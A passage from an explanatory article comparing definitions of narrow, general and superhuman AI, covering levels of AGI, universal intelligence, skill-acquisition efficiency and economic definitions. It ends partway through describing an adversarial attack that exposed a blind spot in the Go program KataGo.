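# Narrow, general and superhuman AI: how abstraction and transfer to new environments tell them apart

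## What narrow, general and superhuman AI mean

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) classify systems by what they can do and how that compares with what people can do. A narrow system is skilled at one task or a small family of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, human-level ability across cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Superhuman means better than a specified human standard, which may be a typical person, an expert or the best person alive. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a general system that is superhuman across most cognitive domains. A system can be both narrow and superhuman, as some programs that play the board game Go are, so these labels don't form a single scale.

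*Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) describes a pattern typical of narrow AI: after a small change in the context or the required behaviour, people generally have to reprogram or reconfigure the system before it performs as well as it did. A hypothetical change to the rules of Go illustrates this. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and whoever controls more of it at the end wins. Suppose a program beats every human at the game, and then the rules change so that the first player to capture a stone wins. A mediocre club player would need a few minutes, and maybe two or three practice games, to adjust. A program that has only ever played standard Go couldn't be told about the change, and it would still choose moves that gain territory, as it learned to do over millions of practice games. Its engineers would have to alter the code and train it again. The program also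 couldn't summarise a letter or plan a trip, both of which the club player can do.

### How well and how widely

The program is better than the club player at Go and worse at nearly everything else, so any single ranking of the two leaves out information. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, separates performance from generality. Performance, or depth, is how a system compares with people on a given task. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance.

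The most familiar narrow systems perform at a high level. Morris and colleagues put AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults in their games. They put AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, above the world's top scientists at that task. Their example of a narrow system with low performance is SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that followed typed instructions about a simulated table of toy blocks.

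A system can also be general but perform at a low level. The chatbots of 2023, such as early ChatGPT, would attempt almost any request in words, and Morris and colleagues rated them as equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better on most kinds of request. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) similarly contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs that produce text by predicting the next word), which were general but barely articulate. Morris and colleagues classify calculator software as "No AI", so under their scheme a system can beat every human at a task without being AI.

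The remaining combination is high performance across a wide range of tasks. An educated adult is the uncontroversial example, at least by everyday standards. In 2023, Morris and colleagues found no machine that matched the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The leading candidate now is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and its scores are uneven. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* lists 100 per cent on a test of building software exploits and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating multi-step office workflows. Neither score shows how Astra compares with people, because that requires measuring what share of the same tasks people solve under the same conditions. Even a low score could be superhuman if most professionals fail the test.

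Although performance and breadth are separate questions, a claim about breadth is incomplete until it names a level of performance. Suppose a test has $N$ tasks and a system scores $s_i$ on task $i$, measured as a percentile of skilled adults. Its breadth at threshold $t$ is the share of tasks on which it reaches that threshold:

$$B(t) = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } s_i \ge t}{N}$$

Suppose a system scores at the 20th percentile on eight of ten tasks and at the 95th on the other two. Its breadth is ten out of ten if the threshold $t$ is the 10th percentile, but only two out of ten if $t$ is the 50th. Much of the disagreement over whether language models are already general is about where to set $t$. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the models of that year were AGIs, because they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in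 several languages and learn new tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agreed that the models were broad but not that they were AGIs, arguing that a model which writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct is not yet good enough at those tasks for them to count.

Morris and colleagues use only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this split. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes five levels, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. The objection is fair, because a program that plays both Go and chess is broader than one that plays only Go, and a two-way split hides the difference. But grading breadth makes the choice of tasks matter more, because ten board games and ten unrelated jobs give the same count.

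"General" has never meant "able to do everything". Goertzel thinks unlimited generality is probably impossible with realistic resources, and that people are unlikely to be maximally general either. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, goes further. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* she denies that general intelligence exists at all, in machines or in people, because different problems call for different abilities and some of those abilities conflict. Young children, for instance, learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. This is a serious objection to the idea that generality is a single inner quantity. It is a weaker objection to breadth in the sense above, which only requires a list of tasks and a measurement on each, but it does suggest that a system may gain breadth in one direction while losing it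 in another.

### Tasks, environments and what carries over

A judge needs a few more terms to say anything precise about the Go program's failure under a changed rule. Most of them can be illustrated with examples from a kitchen.

A *task* is a specified problem with a way to score success. Boiling an egg so that the white sets and the yolk stays runny is a task, and you can score it by cutting the egg open. An *environment* is the setting in which someone or something acts. It includes what they can observe, what they can do, how the setting responds and what counts as success. A home kitchen with a gas hob and an office kitchen with only a kettle are different environments for making the same breakfast.

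*Skill* is how well a system performs a given task, however it came to do so. Suppose one cook understands what heat does to an egg and another just follows a four-minute timer. If each produces nine good eggs out of ten, they are equally skilled at the task, and you couldn't tell them apart by having them cook more eggs in the same kitchen. François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC family of puzzle tests, based an influential argument on this distinction. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises it, scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measure skill, and a developer can raise a system's skill with enough training data without giving it any general capacity to reason.

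The *training distribution* is the range of cases a system was trained on. Researchers call a case outside that range *out-of-distribution*. The cook with the timer learned at sea level, so a mountain village is out-of-distribution for her. Water boils at a lower temperature there, and four minutes leaves the egg white runny. The cook who understands heat boils the egg a little longer to make up for the cooler water.

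*Abstraction* means keeping the relation or rule that matters in a case and dropping the rest. In an example from Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), a dog licks the dishes after a machine has washed them. A machine with the routine "wash each plate once" has finished its work, while one that has extracted the routine's purpose, which is to get the plates clean, rinses them again.

*Transfer* is the effect that learning in one task or environment has on performance or learning in another. It can help or hinder. Someone who learned to drive in France already has most of the skills she needs to drive in Britain, but her habits may also make her look the wrong way at junctions.

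These terms help explain why language models divide opinion but Go programs do not. Both kinds of system train on a single task. Agüera y Arcas, whom Musser interviewed, argues that predicting the next word is an unusual task because doing it well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. He says a system that masters it can then transfer what it has learned to an open-ended set of other requests. Musser points out that the parallel with people is weak here, because brain damage can take away a person's language and leave their ability to do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

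Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, is unpersuaded for a different reason. He thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first, and would learn better from far less text. His objection matters for interpreting breadth. If the training data includes nearly everything people have written, a system can seem broad because it transfers well or because its training left out very little, and a list of things it can do will not show which explanation is right.

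### Where the words came from

Researchers have wanted to build broad AI since the field began. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the name "artificial intelligence" took hold, rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that the name seems to have caught on without a formal definition. He also quotes the proposal's claim that the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had, rather than a shortage of machine capacity.

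Starting in 1957, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver, the first program with "general" in its name. It compared the current state of a problem with the goal, picked out a difference between them, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If the operation was not yet available, making it available became a new, smaller goal. The method did not depend on any one subject, but its designers had to supply the abstraction by hand, translating each problem into states, operations and a table showing which operation reduced which difference. Even then, the program could handle only small formal puzzles.

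In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, usually dated to 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His definition is an early version of ASI because it requires far more than human ability across all intellectual activities, which rules out a program that only plays Go.

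The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could destabilise relations between armed powers. Gubrud used it to mean machines that rival the brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. The term did not spread from that paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 as a title for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing with Cassio Pennachin. The book came out in 2007, and its definition included a system's ability to learn to solve problems it had no information about when it was built, which the Go program cannot do.

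Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in the Scientific American article that some researchers in the late 1990s wanted a new term because they were frustrated with a field that seemed to be shrinking to single tasks. Deep Blue had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov, but they saw this as a success in the wrong direction. They used "AGI" for the field's original goal, and "narrow AI" became the name for everyone else's work. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the contrast as an insult. She says it split her colleagues into those who did meaningful work and those who supposedly did not, although many of the narrow projects later helped the whole field advance.

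The meaning of AGI has changed since then. Robots still struggled with laundry and doorknobs while computers got better at mathematics, and by Mitchell's account common definitions then narrowed to cognitive tasks, and later to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's charter defined it in terms of economic value. More recently, ordinary use has blurred the two dimensions again. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or something about consciousness. Goertzel always saw the human level as an arbitrary point on the way to higher ones. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) listed what prominent people seemed to mean by the term, from software that matches a person on almost any single cognitive task, through work worthy of a Nobel Prize, to a machine smarter than the smartest human. A system could meet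 the first of these definitions and fall far short of the last.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*), and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived" (The Tribune, *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition (Business Today, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

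When a claim about narrow, general or superhuman AI lacks a definition, a judge should first establish which one it relies on, because until then no result can count for or against it. The judge then needs to know how much of the result comes from speed and the amount of computation, whether the system has abstracted the idea behind the cases it saw or depends on their surface details, and whether the environment is new to it or a near copy of something in its training. Other questions are which people the system should compete against and how they should prepare, how much of what it learned in one setting carries over to another, and how many attempts it needs in a game whose rules nobody has explained. The answers will often disagree, with an excellent score in one place and a poor one in another, and the judge still has to decide what they add up to.

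## Choosing the definition a claim is judged by

Calling a system AGI can be a modest claim or a very strong one, depending on the definition, so two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI, sorts several existing definitions by how much they demand. It places Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, which the chatbots of 2023 met, at the lowest of five levels. The definition Shane Legg popularised, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, fits best at Level 2, which no general system had reached at the time. OpenAI's definition belongs at Level 4.

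OpenAI's executives have not made it easier to choose a definition of AGI. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the model's release. At the launch, Greg Brockman told reporters that in a couple of years people might look back on this model as the point when AGI was created. Checking that suggestion requires settling on a definition first. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connected the announcement to the definition in OpenAI's charter, while Business Standard pointed out that the launch materials make no formal claim to AGI.

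### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do and ignore how it does it, so a machine needn't think like a person or be conscious to qualify. It should require both generality and performance. It should cover cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, which involve managing one's own thinking (for example, learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help), but leave physical tasks optional. A capable system should qualify even if nobody has deployed it, since the law or public opposition may keep it out of use. The test tasks should have what the paper calls ecological validity, meaning that they resemble things people value in real life, even where those are awkward to score. A definition should also mark stages of progress instead of a single endpoint.

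The stages look like this, with the examples that Morris and colleagues gave. Their ratings of general systems date from September 2023.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU and other simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
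| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess program Stockfish | none yet; this would be ASI |

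Comparing a system with "skilled adults" sets a considerably higher standard than comparing it with all adults. For English writing, the comparison is with adults who are literate and fluent in English, and for Go it would presumably be with people who play. A Go program at the 50th percentile of players would beat almost everybody, because most adults can't play.

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so a few excellent results don't raise it. ChatGPT in 2023 was Competent at short essays and simple programming, but its overall rating was Emerging.

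The scheme's advantage is that it has a place for both the Go champion and the mediocre chatbot, and it turns an argument over a word into a disagreement about a system's level. Its weakness is that Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, or whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people are also better at some tasks than others. The choice of tasks can decide whether a system qualifies. If the pass mark is 90 per cent, a model that matches the median skilled adult on 46 of 50 computer tasks passes with 92 per cent. If the test then gains ten tasks that involve picking up unfamiliar skills or working out what other people are thinking, and the model manages four, its total falls to 50 out of 60, or 83 per cent. It is no longer a Competent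 AGI, although the model itself hasn't changed.

Morris and colleagues propose a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks. A critic could refute a claim just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. The claim would be confirmed once critics had tried enough times that any failures they could still find were too odd to matter. Others decide in advance what to test, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with ten cognitive domains.

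The principles can also conflict. Morris and colleagues estimated that Dall-E 2 was Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best work. A judge who cares about potential would use the higher rating, while one who cares about ecological validity would use the lower. It seems best to report both, along with who was operating the system.

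### Universal intelligence

Legg, who co-wrote the levels paper, had earlier tried to avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence, summarised them as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that summary into a formula.

The formula assumes an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In Go, the observation would be the board, the action would be a move, and the only reward might be a 1 at the end for winning. Legg and Hutter require that the rewards over a whole run never add up to more than 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

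$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. One environment is written $\mu$, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that respect the cap on rewards. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas a long random string has no description much shorter than itself.

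The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by a weight and adds up the results. The environments can't all have the same positive weight, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, halving it for each extra bit of complexity. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on it too. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although a more complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

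The weighting favours breadth. Suppose, for example, that only four environments exist: three simple games with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 4 bits, and Go with 10 (the real figure would be far larger). Their weights are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/1024. A program that always wins at Go but gets no reward elsewhere scores 1/1024, or about 0.001. A learner that gets half the available reward in each simple game but never wins at Go scores about 0.22, more than 200 times as much.

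Legg and Hutter make this argument by comparing Deep Blue with an agent that keeps a table of how much reward followed each action after each observation. The agent picks the action that looks best nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it still ranks above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can exploit them only in chess.

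The measure doesn't depend on human performance, so it isn't limited to tasks people happen to be good at. Its single scale runs from an agent that acts at random up to a theoretical ideal agent called AIXI. But a judge can't use it to score an actual system. $K$ is not computable, because confirming that a program is the shortest for something requires ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether those will ever stop. The sum also covers infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments and replacing $K$ with a computable measure that also counts running time. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on approximating the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition isn't straightforward.

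A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the idealised computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Switching machines changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. That hardly matters for a string millions of bits long, but in this formula complexity is an exponent, so a change of 20 bits can multiply an environment's weight by about a million. If the reference machine had the rules of Go built in as a basic instruction, Go would be one of the simplest environments and the Go program would rank much higher.

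Legg and Hutter knew about this effect in 2007 but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the reference machine was simple. That expectation has not held up well. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Hutter co-wrote both papers, so this is hard to dismiss as hostile criticism.

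Other critics object to the preference for simplicity itself. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments below that threshold. Any single environment above the threshold can add less than $2^{-100}$ to the score, and on most reference machines both Go and running a shop would be above it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to making decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the environments' weights.

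The measure is still useful as an argument because it gives a precise sense in which a world champion at one game can be less intelligent than a poor learner. Deep Blue's low rank doesn't depend on anyone's choice of human tasks, though it does require a reference machine that wasn't chosen to favour chess.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Legg and Hutter judge an agent by how well it performs across environments, regardless of how it acquired its abilities. A huge look-up table of prepared answers would get the top score if it did well in enough environments. Chollet (2019) disagrees in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, arguing that a judge needs to know how a system acquired its skill.

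His reason is that developers can increase a system's skill without making it any better at coping with something new. One way is to add priors, which are whatever a system knows or has built in before it meets the task. An engineer who writes out the reply to every question a chatbot might receive has built a skilled chatbot, but all the intelligence involved was the engineer's. Another way is to add training data. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with the right action attached, and handle a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough stored situations it could master the game, but it would still deal with novelty by the same crude matching.

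Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days strategies that reliably beat it. It also played only a version of the game with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns priors and experience into new skills, across a stated range of tasks. In simplified form:

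$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of}\left[\text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

Each term in the fraction compares an amount of information with the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Priors are the share of that solution present in the system at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while practising. Repeating something the system has already absorbed adds nothing to this total, but if a slow learner needs the same lesson again, the repeat counts. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system could not get from its starting state and the simplest behaviour that worked in training. If that behaviour also works in the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score, however well the system does. The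 full formula also weights each task by how much the judge values it, and each course of training by how likely it is.

Suppose two systems learn a new card game, and both reach the level of a decent club player, which counts as a skill of 0.8. System A starts with little relevant knowledge (priors of 0.1), picks the game up from a few hands (experience of 0.4), and has to work out half of the solution for itself (generalisation difficulty of 0.5). System B's engineers have programmed in most of the strategy (priors of 0.6), and it needs its lessons repeated (experience of 0.4), which leaves a generalisation difficulty of only 0.2. Their scores are

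$$A: \; 0.8 \times \frac{0.5}{0.1 + 0.4} = 0.8 \qquad\qquad B: \; 0.8 \times \frac{0.2}{0.6 + 0.4} = 0.16$$

Anyone watching them play would call it a draw. By Chollet's measure, A is five times as intelligent on this task.

Chollet also separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. A trained Go network is a skill program, and in his view it is no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on, though the training procedure might be. This distinction is clear for Go but blurry for a language model, which is a product of training and can also learn new tasks from examples in a conversation.

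On the choice of tasks, Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem. A method can only excel by suiting some problems better than others, and this is true of people too. They are good at finding a nearly shortest round trip through a few points on a map, but do worse than a very simple mechanical rule at finding the longest. Chollet concludes that a judge should compare machines with people on tasks that matter to people, and should say so openly. Legg and Hutter reply correctly that the theorem doesn't apply to their scale, because it weights problems unevenly. But Leike and Hutter's result makes Legg and Hutter's weights look like a choice too, and the reason for Chollet's choice is more obvious.

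The formula in Chollet's definition relies on the same uncomputable measure of complexity, so in practice it can guide the design of tests but can't give an exact score. Priors are especially hard to quantify. Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, and says that a system with more built-in knowledge than people are born with should not take a test designed around human priors. It is hard to see how a model trained on a large part of the internet could meet that condition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions more generally whether an idea as broad as intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. And a hospital choosing diagnostic software may reasonably care only about whether the software is accurate, even if it learned inefficiently.

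Astra's results illustrate the difficulty with priors. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives scores of 99.9 per cent and 62.7 per cent, depending on the software that connected the model to the games. It adds that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels. Counting actions gives some idea of how much experience the model needed in the games, but not of how much useful knowledge it already had, which is the other half of Chollet's denominator.

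### Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

Chollet's formula penalizes a system for the information it uses but not for computing time. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, includes limits on both in his definition. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) first argues that a good working definition should stay close to ordinary usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. He then defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources".

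On Wang's definition, a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly by checking every possible continuation shows no intelligence, because it has all the knowledge and time it needs and never has to adapt. Someone who has missed the last train in an unfamiliar town, with little battery left on her phone, does have to adapt. She doesn't know everything relevant and has no time to think through everything she does know, but she has to act anyway, and she'll probably plan better next time.

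That matches the common intuition that brute calculation isn't really thinking, and it gives Wang the sharp boundary he wants. He also claims, in his manuscript of the paper, that the definition explains many features of human cognition.

Legg and Hutter had already objected to definitions of this kind, including an earlier version of Wang's. They argued that a resource limit is either superfluous, because every real system has one, or wrong. They thought that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be strange to say that machines built with it weren't intelligent. Wang would have to accept that a machine with enough knowledge and computing power for everything it faced was no longer intelligent, and many people would see that as a reason to reject the definition. Legg and Hutter's other example is weaker, because Wang defines intelligence by the conditions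 a system copes with and doesn't count a small brain as an advantage. They say that a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving wouldn't seem more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, Crosby and Shevlin make a milder criticism. They agree that he captures many components of intelligence but think success at tasks should count for slightly more, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent. Anyone judging a claim by Wang's short definition soon meets this problem. The definition identifies a kind of system without setting a level of achievement, so a machine that adapts slowly and badly might qualify while one that performs flawlessly without adapting does not.

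The Go program can't examine every continuation in the time available, so its resources are insufficient. But once its engineers have finished training it, it learns nothing from the matches it plays. It therefore doesn't adapt, as the change to first-capture rules would show. A language model can adjust to instructions and examples during a conversation, although its trained parameters usually stay fixed and it may lose the adjustment when the conversation ends. Whether such a temporary change is adaptation in Wang's sense depends on how long he would require it to last.

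### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at ...". This definition includes neither learning nor efficiency, so a system that had memorised how to do every job would qualify even if it could never learn another one. Because "systems" is plural, a reader could argue that thousands of narrow programs would qualify together.

The economic definition is attractive because it concerns something with large consequences that outsiders can observe. Morris and colleagues credit it with focusing on performance and suggesting money as a unit of measurement. They also see two faults in it. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional understanding, have no well-defined price. And economic value implies deployment, so a system capable of a job could still fail the test because the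 law reserved that job for people.

The wording leaves a judge with several decisions. "Outperform humans" could mean outperforming the average person, the average worker in the job or the best one. "Most" could mean most occupations, most hours of work or most wages. Suppose a system outperforms humans only in jobs that account for 40 per cent of all hours but 60 per cent of all pay. It meets the definition if the judge counts pay, but not if the judge counts hours. Whether to count physical work matters even more, because a model without a body can't lay bricks or bathe a patient. Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that the company doesn't mean to include such work, but the charter's definition doesn't exclude it.

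What counts as valuable work also shifts towards whatever machines still do badly, because the price of a task tends to fall once a machine does it cheaply. A judge could deal with this by fixing the list of jobs and their wages at a particular date.

GPT-6 Astra has come closest to meeting the "highly autonomous" part of the definition. Business Standard reports that it completed 72.6 per cent of OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes per task. Astra also scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. These are real gains in working without supervision, but the scores again lack a comparison with human workers, and computer work is only part of the work people are paid to do.

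### Two systems under five definitions

Which definition to use depends on what the answer is for. A labour ministry preparing for unemployment should judge a system by the economically valuable work it can do, and won't be much interested in how many examples it needed to learn that work. A researcher testing whether a new training method produces better learners should use Chollet's definition, because the number of examples matters more there than the economic value of the work. The levels suit comparisons between products, provided the judge publishes the list of tasks. The judge should choose a definition before looking at the scores, because it is equally easy to find one that Astra meets or one that it fails.

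Only the levels and OpenAI's charter set something close to a threshold for AGI. Universal intelligence and skill-acquisition efficiency are quantities with no such threshold, so a judge can use them only to rank systems against each other or against people. Wang's definition only separates intelligent systems from other kinds. The table applies all five definitions to AlphaGo after its training and to Astra, and marks a verdict "undecided" where the evidence doesn't settle it.

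| Definition | AlphaGo, after training | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Narrow, Level 4 (Exceptional) | General, at least Level 1 (Emerging). Undecided whether it reaches Level 2 or higher: there is no agreed set of tasks with results from skilled adults |
| Universal intelligence | Very low, by the argument about Deep Blue, unless the reference machine favours Go | Undecided: nobody can compute the exact value. Probably far above AlphaGo on an ordinary reference machine, because it can act in many more environments |
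| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Not itself intelligent, since it is a skill program. Its training procedure bought skill at one game with a great deal of practice | Undecided: it needs few actions in unfamiliar games, but nobody has measured its priors |
| Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources | Fails: it plays under time limits but no longer adapts | Undecided: it adjusts within a conversation, and it isn't clear that this is enough |
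| Most economically valuable work | Fails: it does one task, with little economic value | Undecided: more autonomous than its predecessor, but without a comparison with workers across most paid work. Fails if physical work counts in full and makes up most of the total |

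## Separating computing power from general capability

A pocket calculator multiplies two ten-digit numbers faster than a person can write them down, but nobody mistakes this for general intelligence. The user still has to work out what to calculate. To split a restaurant bill between four friends, one of whom didn't drink, somebody has to decide which numbers matter, what to divide by what, and whether the answer is plausible. The calculator only applies its designers' rules of arithmetic to whatever the user enters, and it does so just as quickly when the user enters the wrong calculation.

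The same check works on programs that seem more like they think. A judge can list what people supplied, imagine the program without it, and estimate how much of the ability would remain.

### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it examined 200 million chess positions a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, estimated that Kasparov examined two. Despite being a hundred million times faster, Deep Blue won the six-game match by only one point. Kasparov made up for most of this difference in speed by knowing which positions were worth examining.

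Deep Blue also had a good deal of chess knowledge, which its designers built in. It was an IBM supercomputer with 30 nodes, each holding 16 specialised chess chips. The chips generated legal moves, scored the resulting positions, and stopped searching a line of play once they found a strong enough reply. According to slides about the chip from Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, speed was a secondary goal. The designers' priorities were to include every term for evaluating positions that they could find in chess books, add others to cover the known weaknesses of chess computers, and leave connections for extra hardware in case new weaknesses appeared.

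People supplied Deep Blue with the rules, the goal and most of the judgement. Without the scoring terms, it couldn't have compared two positions unless its search reached the end of the game from both. A small change to how the knight moves would have made the move-generating circuits wrong on all 480 chips.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess without chess books, by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and estimates how promising each move is and who will win. A search uses those estimates to choose which continuations to explore, and usually finds a better move than the network would pick alone. After self-play, training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and predict the winners. The improved network guides a better search, and the cycle repeats. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind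 report on what might follow human-level AI, describes how AlphaZero reached superhuman play at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) this way, without any change to its underlying design.

That is much broader than Deep Blue, but the breadth is in the training method, since each trained network plays only one game. People also supplied the rules and the goal. The rules of a board game determine exactly what the board will look like after any sequence of moves, so AlphaZero could use them as a perfect simulator to play millions of practice games and look ahead in each one. Someone who wants to open a café can't practice it millions of times, and no set of rules determines how many customers will come on a given day.

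DeepMind's later program MuZero did without part of this help by learning its own model of the results of its actions. It still had a score to maximise and as many practice games as it needed. If the café owner could supply only one opening and no agreed measure of success, MuZero's method would have very little to learn from.

### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

KataGo is an open-source Go program that trains much like AlphaZero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) because they expected it to be unusually hard to beat. They measured its computation in "visits", roughly the number of positions it considers before each move, and estimated that at 4,096 visits it was already much stronger than the best human players.

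The attacking program, called the adversary, could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's internal numbers. It trained by playing repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, whereas a program in normal self-play learns from both sides' moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

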